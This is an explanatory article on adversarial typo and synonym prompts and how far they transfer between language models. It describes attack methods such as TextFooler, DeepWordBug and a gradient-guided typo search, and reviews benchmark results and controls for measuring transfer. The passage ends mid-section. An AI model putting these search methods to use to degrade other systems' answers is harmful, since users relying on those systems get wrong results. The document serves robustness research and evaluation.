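# Why typo and synonym prompts that fool one language model often fool others, and why small changes of wording matter at all

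## What is an adversarial prompt made of typos or synonyms, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text a person gives it, such as a question or an instruction. Misspelling a word in the prompt or replacing it with a synonym sometimes changes the model's answer, even though a human reader would think both versions mean the same thing. An adversarial prompt contains edits that someone chose because they make a model answer worse. Some of these prompts also make other models answer worse, including models that weren't used to choose the edits. Researchers call this transfer, and they disagree about how common it is.

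Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, open with a school maths question that contains two typos: "year" is spelled "yar" and "has" is spelled "haas". The question says that a novelist named Regina wrote 9 novels last year, which is three quarters of the number she has written this year, and asks for this year's number. The answer is 12. Hardly any human reader would be confused by the typos, but the model given this version wrote "A" in place of Regina's name in its first step, reversed the relation between the two years in its second, and got the final answer wrong. *FlashThink* (2025), a paper on making models reason more briefly, prints the question without the typos, and there the model DeepSeek-R1 reaches 12 and checks it several ways. Gan and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-R1, so this is not a controlled comparison,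 but it gives a fair picture of this kind of failure.

### How a model reads a prompt

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The model receives these numbers instead of letters. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer strings are split into several. For example, a tokenizer that keeps "year" whole may well split "yar" into "y" and "ar". A typo that looks minor to a person can therefore replace a token that was very common in the model's training data with two that have little to do with time.

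The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every list using the other tokens in the text. The list for a piece of text at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. As the layers revise these representations, context can make up for a misspelling. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that some components of a model correct for typos in this way.

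From the last layer the model computes a probability for every token in its list as the next one. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer a₁, a₂, …, aₘ is therefore a product:

p(answer | prompt) = p(a₁ | prompt) × p(a₂ | prompt, a₁) × … × p(aₘ | prompt, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

The prompt appears in every factor, so an edit to it can shift every step of the answer. Later factors also include the tokens the model has already written. In the Regina case, the model wrote a muddled first step, then computed the second from text that included it. Writing out the reasoning before answering usually helps a model do better, but it also lets an early mistake affect more later steps.

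### Instruction and question

Most prompts in this research combine an instruction, which tells the model what kind of task to do, with a question, which gives the particular case. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 4,788 adversarial prompts over 13 datasets, writes the input as [P, x], where P is the instruction and x is the question, sometimes with a few worked examples in between. It uses the word "prompt" for P alone, which can confuse readers who move between papers. Its attacks edit only P. Because one instruction is used for a whole dataset, they search for an edit that causes errors on many questions at once.

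Gan and colleagues instead edit the question and any answer options, giving each question its own typos. They leave the standard "think step by step" line unchanged so that the model is still told to reason. The claim that "the prompts transfer" therefore means different things in the two papers. For Zhu and colleagues, it means that a damaged instruction lowers another model's average score over a dataset, while for Gan and colleagues, a batch of individually damaged questions lowers that average.

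Where the typos go seems to matter a good deal. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the small open model Mistral-7B scored 50.0% with clean prompts. When Gan and colleagues misspelled words in the instruction, using a method from Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, the score stayed at 50.0%. Four typos in each question lowered it to 39.1%. The typos in the instruction and those in the questions were found by different search methods, so the difference can't be attributed to position alone. Still, it is plausible that a model can cope with a garbled instruction when the question makes the task obvious, but has less other information to use when the garbled words carry the facts of the problem.

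### Four levels of edit

Zhu and colleagues sort edits by how much text they change. They illustrate each kind by editing the same instruction, which asks the model, as a mathematics instructor, to calculate the answer to a problem.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Letters inside a word | "instructor" becomes "iestructor"; "answer" becomes "answex" |
| Word | One word gives way to a synonym or a word that fits the context | "answer" becomes "sum" |
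| Sentence | Irrelevant text joins the instruction | "and false is not true", or the string "KjPJJ2a7RB" |
| Meaning-preserving rewrite | The whole instruction takes a new form | "Compute the result of", followed by the problem |

Zhu and colleagues produced the rewrites by writing instructions in six languages, including Arabic and Korean, and translating them into English. They hoped to capture the phrasing of people who write English as a foreign language. Unlike the other levels, the sentence level keeps every original word and only adds noise.

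Gan and colleagues are stricter about character-level changes. They allow four kinds of typo: hitting a neighbouring key ("thr" for "the"), doubling a letter, dropping a letter and adding an extra space. They exclude shuffled words, random capitals and digits in place of letters because they reason that a user would notice and correct them. They also never double a digit, because that could change the answer to a maths problem.

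An adversarial prompt is supposed to keep its original meaning, but word-level edits are more likely than typos to change it. One of the methods in *PromptRobust* replaced "answer" in the sample instruction with "address", which makes no sense for a maths problem. Zhu and colleagues had five volunteers compare 100 edited prompts with their originals, and on average the volunteers accepted at least 85% of them. They rejected one that told the model to "pause between" two labels instead of "choose", but accepted another that told it to resolve a mathematical "answer" instead of a "question", so the standard was fairly generous. Zhu and colleagues report that their conclusions hold without the rejected prompts. The problem still matters for transfer, because if an edit has changed the task unnoticed, several models may "fail" together simply by following the new wording.

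### Slips, searched edits and jailbreaks

People often make typos without trying to fool a model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, released MulTypo, a program that imitates these typos using each language's keyboard layout and typing habits. MulTypo does not look for harmful typos, but when Zhao and colleagues ran it on the inputs of 18 open models, scores fell consistently, most of all on tasks that require reasoning or longer written output.

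An adversarial typo is one that a program selects by trying many candidate edits on a model and keeping the one that does the most harm, often repeating the process on the result. Zhu and colleagues and Gan and colleagues both describe their edits as imitations of ordinary user error. That is fair for any single edit, since anyone might type "yar", but it is misleading about how often users would meet the damage, because a user is very unlikely to make the particular set of typos that a search finds. Four typos placed at random in each question lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, the collection of school maths problems that includes the one about Regina, from 43.7% to 39.2%. Four typos found by Gan and colleagues' search lowered it to 27.1%.

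Jailbreaks are a different subject, although papers on them also use the terms "adversarial prompt" and "transfer". A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get past a model's safety rules. It succeeds when the model does something its developers trained it to refuse, whereas a typo prompt succeeds when the model gets a harmless question wrong. Gan and colleagues' search even favours typos that make the model more likely to reply that it can't answer, which is the opposite of a jailbreak's aim. A jailbreak also doesn't need to keep the meaning of an earlier, clean prompt. Evidence that jailbreaks transfer between models is therefore weak evidence about typos and synonyms, and vice versa.

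### Source, target and transfer

The source model is the one used to search for the prompt. A target model is any other model the prompt is then tried on. Gan and colleagues used Mistral-7B as a source, and their targets included larger open models (Vicuna-33B, Mixtral) and ChatGPT. Transfer is how much a prompt found on the source also harms the target. The search doesn't use the target, so whatever makes the prompt work on the target must already be present in that model.

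Transfer matters partly because searching for adversarial prompts takes many trial runs, and some methods need access to a model's internal numbers, which companies often keep private. Zhu and colleagues found a search on GPT-4 too expensive, so they tested it with prompts they had found on ChatGPT. GPT-4 held up better than ChatGPT, but they rightly concede that this may reflect weak transfer more than a sturdy model, because a fair test would have needed prompts chosen against GPT-4.

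Zhu and colleagues call transfer marginal, while Gan and colleagues call it remarkable. They edited different parts of the prompt and tested different models, so both could be right about what they tested. A drop in the target model's score does not by itself prove transfer in any interesting sense, because random typos also lower scores. Only a comparison with random edits on the same questions can separate transfer from the effect of typos in general.

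### Where the idea came from

Researchers found transfer in image recognition a decade before anyone looked for it in prompts. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network mislabel it, and found changes too faint to see. To test whether each change exploited an accident of one network's training, they split 60,000 images of handwritten digits in half, trained two networks of different shapes on one half and trained a third on the other. Then they altered a set of test images until the first network got every one wrong. The second network misread 26.2% of these images. The third, trained on different images, misread 5.9%, a small effect compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. But when they strengthened the same alterations by roughly half, the third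 network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that strength.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that networks that misread the same altered image often agreed on the wrong label. Errors peculiar to each network would not explain this agreement. Their explanation starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting each of n inputs by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight moves the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight, so invisible shifts to enough pixels can change the total a lot. They argued that networks behave in a nearly linear way and that those trained on the same task learn similar weights, so the same shifts mislead them all. To test this, they compared a deep network with two other classifiers. When a simple linear classifier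 and the deep network both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a much less linear classifier and the deep network. They did not claim to have explained every shared mistake.

By 2016, transfer was a working method of attack. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it and pass them to the real target. After only 800 queries to each service, they got Amazon's commercial classifier to mislabel 96.19% of these inputs and Google's to mislabel 88.94%. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, adds that an attacker who trains a substitute on unrelated data depends partly on luck, and that transfer improves as the substitute learns to imitate the target.

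None of this applies to text without adaptation. A typo visibly replaces one or two tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, rather than changing thousands of inputs, each by an amount too small to see.

### Two puzzles

One puzzle is why typos make even a single model fail. A model that can work out three quarters of a number, and whose training text contained many misspellings, should be able to read "yar" as "year" and answer as usual. With most typos on most questions, that is roughly what happens, so an explanation has to cover why many edits don't affect the answer as well as why a few make it wrong.

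The other puzzle is why typos that fool one model often fool another. If each model had its own weak spots, caused by accidents of its training, then typos chosen for their effect on Mistral-7B would hurt Vicuna-33B no more than random typos would. Any extra harm has to come from something the two models share, and explaining why one model fails on "yar" would not by itself identify what that is.

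## How are such prompts found, and how much harm do they do to the model they were found on?

Zhu and colleagues write the search for an adversarial prompt as an optimisation problem. The aim is to pick the edit δ, out of an allowed set C, that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ L( f([P + δ, x]), y ), taken over every pair (x, y) in D

Here D is a dataset of questions x with their correct answers y, P is the clean instruction, and f is the model, which takes the instruction and question joined together as input. The plus sign means "apply the edit". L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Because the formula adds up the losses, the edit with the highest total may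 still improve the model's answers to some questions. When an attack edits a single question instead of a shared instruction, there is no sum and δ applies to x.

Without the constraint C, the problem would be trivial, because deleting the instruction would usually do more harm than a typo. C might allow only synonyms, or limit the number of changed letters. The real requirement is that a human reader would take the edited prompt to mean the same thing, but no program can check that directly, so C has to stand in for it.

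Text is hard to search because words can't be changed gradually. Someone attacking an image can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, but there is no word halfway between "answer" and "sum". Trying every combination is also infeasible, since a sentence of 20 words, each with 50 possible substitutes, has about 10³⁴ versions. Most attacks therefore use a greedy search, which changes one word, keeps the substitute that hurts the model's performance most, and moves on to the next word. This can easily miss the worst combination, so the damage it finds is a lower limit on what the allowed edits could do.

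### Replacing words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced a word-level method called TextFooler. They built it for classifiers, models that give each text a probability for every label in a short list, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. It is a black-box method, meaning that it needs only the model's outputs and not its internal numbers. For each text it works as follows:

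1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. If a model is 95% sure that a review is negative, and 60% sure once "contrived" is gone, then "contrived" scores 0.35. If the deletion changes the predicted label, add the new label's gain to the score. Rank the words by score, leaving out words such as "the" and "when".
2. Take the top word and look up its 50 nearest neighbours in a table that gives every word a list of numbers, built so that synonyms lie close together.
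3. Throw out neighbours that are a different part of speech. Put each of the rest into the sentence, and throw it out if a separate model rates the new sentence as too unlike the original.
4. If any remaining substitute makes the classifier choose a wrong label, keep the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stop. If none does, keep the one that lowers the correct label's probability most and go on to the next word.

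In one film review, TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which reversed the classifier's output. The main target was BERT, a language model that researchers trained further for each task. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with about one word in six changed. When Jin and colleagues skipped the step that ranks words by importance and changed the same share of words at random positions, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The program still chose the most harmful synonym for each of those words, so the difference came from the choice of positions.

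Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, kept the ranking but used BERT itself to propose replacements that fit the context. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, their attack cut accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, while TextFooler changed 12.8% and cut it to 6.6%. But a word that fits the context can still change the meaning, as when "I like the cat" becomes "I like the dog". BERT also doesn't distinguish synonyms from opposites, so Li and colleagues had to use a dictionary to remove opposites when the task was to judge sentiment.

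### Misspelling words

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepWordBug, a program that also starts by ranking words. One version scores each word by replacing it with a marker for "unknown" and recording the change in the prediction. Another compares the prediction just before the model reads the word with the prediction just after. The program then goes down the ranking and misspells each word by swapping two neighbouring letters ("Team" becomes "Taem"), substituting a letter ("Texm"), deleting one ("Tem") or inserting one ("Tezam"). It continues until it reaches a limit, which Gao and colleagues set at 30 letter changes.

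The program changes the letters at random and doesn't check which misspelling does the most harm. This hardly mattered for the word-based classifiers of the time, which had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same unknown word, so "Taem" and "Texm" were identical to them. Over eight datasets, misspelling the words chosen by the best scoring rule cut the accuracy of one such classifier by 68% on average, in relative terms, while misspelling random words cut it by 7%. Current language models split a misspelled word into smaller tokens, so different misspellings of one word give the model different input, and it makes sense to test several.

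*TextBugger* (2018) generates five variants of each important word and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. For "foolish", the variants are "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". The last is a near-synonym, not a typo, so results for this method can mix the two kinds of edit, although Zhu and colleagues class it as a character-level attack.

Zhu and colleagues used all four methods to attack instructions, scoring each candidate instruction on a whole set of questions. Finding one adversarial prompt took about 100 passes over the dataset on average, or about 100,000 model answers for a sample of 1,000 questions. They also kept DeepWordBug's limit of 30 letter changes, which Gao and colleagues had chosen for texts averaging more than 600 characters. The maths instruction that Zhu and colleagues print as an example has fewer than 90 characters. The searches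 seem to have stopped well short of the limit, since the misspelled instructions that Zhu and colleagues print contain between two and five changed letters.

### The Adversarial Typo Attack

Gan and colleagues needed a different measure of harm. A classifier gives the correct label a probability that a program can read off at once, but a model that reasons aloud reaches its answer only after many sentences, and there are many acceptable ways to get there. Their Adversarial Typo Attack therefore measures how likely the model is to reply with one fixed sentence: "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." If T is this sentence and Q is the question, the loss is

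L = −log p(T | Q)

and the search tries to make it small, because a small loss means a likely refusal. This looks like the reverse of Zhu and colleagues' formula, which makes a loss large, but theirs is the loss on the correct answer. A fixed target works for every question, and the program can score it without letting the model write out its reasoning.

The attack is white-box, meaning that it uses the model's internal numbers. It repeats these steps once for every typo it is to make:

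1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each word, which shows how fast the loss would change if the numbers representing that word shifted slightly. Keep the words with the largest gradients.
2. Make a batch of candidates. For each, pick one of these words at random, then a letter in it, then one of the four permitted keyboard errors, and apply the error.
3. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the lowest loss.

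A gradient describes the effect of tiny shifts, but a typo can replace a word's tokens outright. The program therefore uses the gradient only to choose where to look, then tests what each typo actually does in the third step. It compares the candidates with one another but not with the question before the edit, so it always makes an edit, even when every candidate in the batch is worse than making none.

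Refusal is only a proxy, because Gan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the final answer is wrong. In the example of Regina the novelist, the model reasoned its way to a wrong answer without refusing. The proxy still works well enough. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for four small open models, each attacked with typos found on that same model.

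| Model | Clean | 1 typo | 2 typos | 4 typos | 8 typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 15.1 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 27.3 | 21.8 | 19.7 | 14.7 | 10.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |

One well-chosen typo lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy by five points, and eight lower it by more than half. Gemma-7B loses only 1.2 points from the first typo, which may be little more than noise. It scored 29.8% with the four typos that the search found and 40.3% with four at random places, slightly above its score with no typos, so nearly all the harm to this model comes from the choice of typo. The losses were smaller on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many subjects, where eight typos lowered Mistral-7B's score from 54.6% to 42.7%. This is perhaps partly because a model choosing among four options gets about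 a quarter right by guessing.

Nearly half of the edited words were nouns, and the most common error by far was an extra space. Gan and colleagues suggest that stray spaces are rare in training data. They describe this kind of error as a double space between words, but their printed examples include "object ve" for "objective", where the space replaces a letter and splits the word in two. That is a harsher edit than a double space, and it probably accounts for a good part of the harm.

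### What the performance drop rate measures

Zhu and colleagues report harm as a performance drop rate:

PDR = 1 − (score with the edited prompt ÷ score with the clean prompt)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the PDR is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25, so the model has lost a quarter of its score. The measure is relative because the datasets use different scales. Translation, for instance, has its own score, which is very different from accuracy.

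Because PDR divides the drop in score by the clean score, a small drop in points becomes a large PDR when the clean score is low. On the eight typos in the table above, Gemma-2B has a PDR of 0.70 and Mistral-7B has one of 0.56, so Gemma-2B looks more fragile, although it lost 10.5 points and Mistral-7B lost 24.5. Both figures are correct, but PDR measures relative loss, so a weak model will often look worse on it because it had few points to lose.

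Edits that improve accuracy cause even more trouble. If an edit raises accuracy from 10% to 24%, the PDR is 1 − 24/10 = −1.4. A PDR can never go above 1, because a score can't fall below zero, but it has no lower limit. In an average, this one prompt would cancel out two others that each cut a model's score by 70%. Zhu and colleagues' transfer results for the model Vicuna contain averages of this kind.

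PDR also doesn't account for guessing. On questions with two possible answers, a model whose accuracy drops from 90% to 50% does no better than random guessing, yet its PDR is only 0.44.

### How much harm PromptRobust found

PromptRobust, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, covers eight tasks, from judging sentiment and grammar to translation and maths, using 13 datasets. For each model and dataset, they wrote ten instructions that describe the task and ten that give the model a role, such as a mathematics instructor. They tested both types with and without three worked examples, then attacked the three best prompts from each of the four combinations. Attacking these 12 prompts per dataset with seven methods on five models would give 5,460 adversarial prompts. They left out four datasets for two models that gave meaningless answers on them, which reduced the total to 4,788. The models are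 long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Attack | Level | Average PDR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | Word | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| TextFooler | Word | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Rewrites by way of other languages | Whole instruction | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| TextBugger | Character | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| DeepWordBug | Character | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| CheckList (random string added) | Sentence | 0.12 | 0.23 |
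| StressTest (irrelevant statement added) | Sentence | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The 39% figure for word-level attacks in the paper's introduction does not match the paper's own results. The standard deviations are about as large as the averages or larger, since many edits barely changed a model's score and some lowered it drastically. A drop of a fifth or a third is therefore not typical.

Prompts with worked examples lost less performance, with an average PDR of 0.21 compared with about 0.33 for those without. This fits the idea that a model can still do a task despite a garbled instruction if something else in the prompt makes the task clear.

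PDR varied more between models than between attacks. It averaged 0.08 for UL2, 0.13 for T5-large, 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Llama2 and 0.69 for Vicuna. Vicuna's figure needs careful interpretation because the model did badly even before it was attacked. Its clean accuracy on film reviews averaged 21%, although guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%, so it must often have replied with something other than "positive" or "negative". On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Vicuna's clean accuracy averaged 12.9% and its PDR was 0.67, while ChatGPT's accuracy averaged 76.7% and its PDR was 0.13. From those averages, Vicuna would lose about nine percentage points and ChatGPT about ten. The true starting points were higher, because the attacks used each model's best prompts, but the comparison shows that Vicuna's 0.69 is a poor measure of how much ability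 it lost.

Some of the harm is a failure to follow the answer format. Zhu and colleagues describe a case where a misspelled instruction led a model to answer "None of the above choices" when the only choices were positive and negative. Their scoring counts this as an error, and it is one for a user, but the model may still have understood the review.

Choosing the best prompts is also a problem, because when someone tries ten wordings and keeps the three that suit a model best, almost any rewording, even a random one, is likely to lower the score a little. PromptRobust does not include random edits for comparison, so we cannot tell how much of a PDR of 0.17 or 0.33 comes from the search.

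### Do the edits keep the meaning?

The harm matters only if the edited prompt still asks for the same thing. Zhu and colleagues' volunteers accepted 85% of the prompts they judged, but that figure pools typos, synonyms and rewrites, and it rests on only 100 of 4,788 prompts. Because the damage is so uneven, a modest share of prompts with a changed meaning could account for much of it. Removing the rejected prompts lowers the averages for word-level attacks only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.29 and from 0.33 to 0.31, which is partly reassuring. But the figure for added random strings rises from 0.12 to 0.16 in the same comparison, even though the volunteers judged none of those prompts, so something besides the rejections must differ between the two sets of results.

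Earlier work also gives reason to doubt that these word-level methods preserve meaning. Jin and colleagues asked judges how similar TextFooler's sentences were to the originals, and the average for film reviews was 0.91 out of 1. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that people will call two sentences similar just because most of the words are the same. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, below the 4 that meant "agree". For example, it had changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

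Morris and colleagues then tightened the similarity filters to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, and the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some of the attacks that still worked changed very little. In one, changing "film" to "films" in a scathing one-line review made BERT call it positive.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also found that people generally disagreed that the new word kept the meaning. This held for every attack in the study, whether or not people saw the surrounding sentence. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) traces part of the problem to methods that look up synonyms in a dictionary without checking which sense of the word the sentence uses. This is probably how "address" came to replace "answer" in Zhu and colleagues'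 maths instruction, since one can address a question or answer it. Their filter for single words was also a little looser than Jin and colleagues' original, with a minimum similarity of 0.6 instead of 0.7.

A more practical test is whether people can still do the task. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. They matched the official label for 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the edited ones. So the edits misled people too, but far less often than they misled the classifiers. For four of the nine attacks, the difference from the originals was not significant.

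Typos preserve meaning better than synonyms do. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of edited texts checked by human annotators, is often cited for discarding more than 85% of what most attacks produced. That figure overstates the loss of meaning, because most of the discarded texts were rejected for failing to fool other models or for having too many changed words. Agreement among the annotators is more informative. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.50 for film reviews edited by TextBugger, which mostly misspells words, and 0.20 for those edited by TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Agreement was higher for TextBugger on all five tasks.

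All these studies used texts to be classified, and changing words may matter less in an instruction. An instruction that calls the model "a knowledgeable everybody" is odd, but it can still make clear that the model should choose A, B, C or D. Even so, part of the harm measured for word-level attacks (0.31 and 0.33) probably comes from slight changes in what the instructions meant, and the lower figures for typos are easier to trust.

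Typos can change the meaning too. Gan and colleagues argue that their typos would be barely noticeable to readers because the edited and original questions still share most of their text. That is weak evidence when the edits change the words that matter most. GPT-4's scores are better evidence: it lost only a few points on the same questions, so most of them must have remained answerable. But one multiple-choice question in their benchmark asks what an objective should not be, and a single missing letter turned the option "Time-bound" into "Tie-bound". A spelling checker would accept both words, and a reader who had never seen the original might not guess which was meant.

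## How can a test tell real transfer from a weakness the models merely share?

To test transfer, researchers usually find edits using a source model, give the edited prompts unchanged to a target model, and compare the target's scores on the edited and clean prompts. Gan and colleagues did this with typos found on Mistral-7B. If a target scores 60% on the clean questions and 50% on the edited ones, its score has dropped ten points, but random typos might have caused some or all of that drop too.

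Some studies count individual texts instead of comparing average scores. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, attacked classifiers by swapping synonyms. Their transfer rate is the percentage of adversarial texts fooling the source model that the target model also mislabels. If 500 texts fool the source and the target mislabels 200 of them, the rate is 40%. This rate includes texts that the target would have mislabeled without any edit. A target that mislabels 15% of clean texts would have a transfer rate of roughly 15% even if the edits had no effect on it. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this problem by using only images that every model in the study classifies correctly before the attack.

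### Harm that any edit would do

To control for general fragility, a test can try random edits on the same target, matching the searched edits in number and kind. Image researchers used such controls early. Szegedy and colleagues measured the effect of random noise on their test images, and *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) did the same.

The choice of control can change a test's conclusion. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the gender-swap result is weak evidence of gender bias. A transfer test has the same structure, with searched edits in place of the gender swap and random edits in place of the paraphrase.

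The random edits also have to be the right size. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of a small Llama model's answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on one type of question and from 5% to 13% on another. For typos, counting the changed letters is not quite enough, because one wrong letter may split a word into two tokens while another splits a word into four.

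Random typos are a fair comparison for searched ones only if both contain the same kinds of error. Gan and colleagues found that random typos lowered scores far less than searched ones, but they drew the random typos from their whole list of permitted errors, while the searched typos were mostly extra spaces. If extra spaces do more harm than other typos, the random mix was too mild a comparison. A closer control would give each question the same number of extra spaces, missing letters and so on as its searched version, but in random places. It should not have to change the same words, because the choice of words is part of what the search found and may be what transfers.

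With this control in place, excess transfer has a simple formula. Let w be 1 when the target answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly. For N questions, where qᵢ is a question, δᵢ is its searched edit and r is a random edit,

excess transfer = (1/N) × Σ [ w(qᵢ + δᵢ) − average of w(qᵢ + r) over several random edits r ]

If a target model gets 45% of questions wrong with searched typos and 42% wrong with matched random typos, the excess is three percentage points, regardless of its score on the unaltered questions.

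Heavy editing makes the test less informative. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that image studies often overestimate transfer because they allow changes large enough to spoil the picture for any model. Its main test allows only a quarter of the usual change. By the same reasoning, excess transfer from one or two typos per question is stronger evidence of real transfer than the same excess from eight.

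### Targets that are easy to harm

Transfer rates are also hard to compare across targets, because a fragile model will have a high rate from almost any source. Yuan and colleagues deal with this by training each target twice, with the same settings but different random starting values. They search for adversarial texts on one copy and try them on the other. This gives the target's base transfer rate, which shows how well edits carry over between models that differ only in their starting values.

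Edits can fool one model more often than another yet transfer to it less well, once we allow for how fragile each model is. Suppose edits found on model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time. If A's base rate is 90% and B's is 60%, the edits fall 20 points short of the base rate on A but only 10 points short on B, so they transfer better to B.

The base rate can't replace the random-edit control. If random edits alone fooled A 65% of the time, C's 70% would be only five points of excess transfer, and you couldn't tell that from A's base rate of 90%. The random-edit rate is a floor and the base rate is a rough ceiling, so a transfer rate is most informative when a study reports both.

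Training a second copy of a large language model for this purpose would be far too expensive. Wang and colleagues use a cheaper substitute, dividing the transfer success rate by the success rate of an attack made directly on the target. Subtracting the transfer rate from the direct rate can rank targets differently. If one target has a transfer rate of 75% and a direct rate of 90%, and another has 20% and 30%, the first has the higher ratio (0.83 against 0.67) but also the larger shortfall (15 points against 10). Publishing the raw rates is safer than publishing either summary alone.

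### Questions that are easy to flip

The most deceptive fault comes from the questions. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 clean questions correctly, but 200 of these are borderline for both. Any edit, searched or random, has a 0.3 probability of flipping a model's answer to a borderline question, independently in each model, and never flips an answer to the other 800. The models therefore have no shared tendency to be fooled by particular edits.

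An attack on the source flips 0.3 × 200 = 60 answers. All 60 questions must be borderline, since no others can flip. The same edits flip 0.3 × 60 = 18 of the target's answers to those questions, or 30%. Fresh random edits on those 60 questions also flip 30%, so excess transfer is zero. Over all 1,000 questions, the target flips on only 60, or 6%. Comparing 30% with 6% would make edits that fool the source look five times as likely as usual to fool the target.

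| Questions | Target flips, edits from the source | Target flips, random edits |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 6% | 6% |
| The 60 on which the source flipped | 30% | 30% |

Comparing the figures within a row gives the right answer. The mistake is to compare the 30% in the bottom row with the 6% in the top row. This produces a false ratio of 1/b, where b is the share of questions that are borderline. The ratio grows as borderline questions become rarer, from 5 when b is 0.2 to 20 when b is 0.05.

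The figure of 200 borderline questions in 1,000 is realistic. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models answered each multiple-choice question in six wordings, and on average a model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions. In the example, five rewordings would flip a borderline question at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, so about 17% of all questions would show a change. But the example exaggerates by making the two models' borderline questions identical. If the two sets were unrelated, the target would flip on about 6% of the source's 60 questions, and the apparent transfer would disappear.

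Real models seem to fall between these extremes. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (Raina and Gales, 2023) found some texts for which synonym swaps could easily fool all four classifiers tested. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how far an input can move before a model changes its label. Two models changed their labels at nearby points in arbitrary directions as well as adversarial ones, so models can fail together even when no one has searched for a change that fools them.

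Ozbulak and colleagues took 19,025 images that seven models all classified correctly, and applied random noise and changes of contrast. About half the images, 9,615, then fooled at least one model. Adversarial transfer on these fragile images was completely different from transfer on the rest, although the models and attacks were the same. A test of transfer therefore needs to do more than check that every model is right on the clean input.

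Borderline questions are also hard to remove in advance. Dropping those on which the model is unsure would miss many of them, since Raina and Gales found confidence a poor guide to which texts are fragile. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, the target model's confidence scored 0.10 at picking out the film reviews that were easy to attack on every model, while a small network trained for the job scored 0.28. Which texts were fragile also depended on the method of attack, since rankings by two synonym methods had a correlation below 0.2. A question that is borderline under synonym swaps may be stable under typos, which is another reason to use random edits of the same kind as the attack.

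Correcting for chance agreement does not solve the problem either. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a study of whether people and image models make the same mistakes, uses a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

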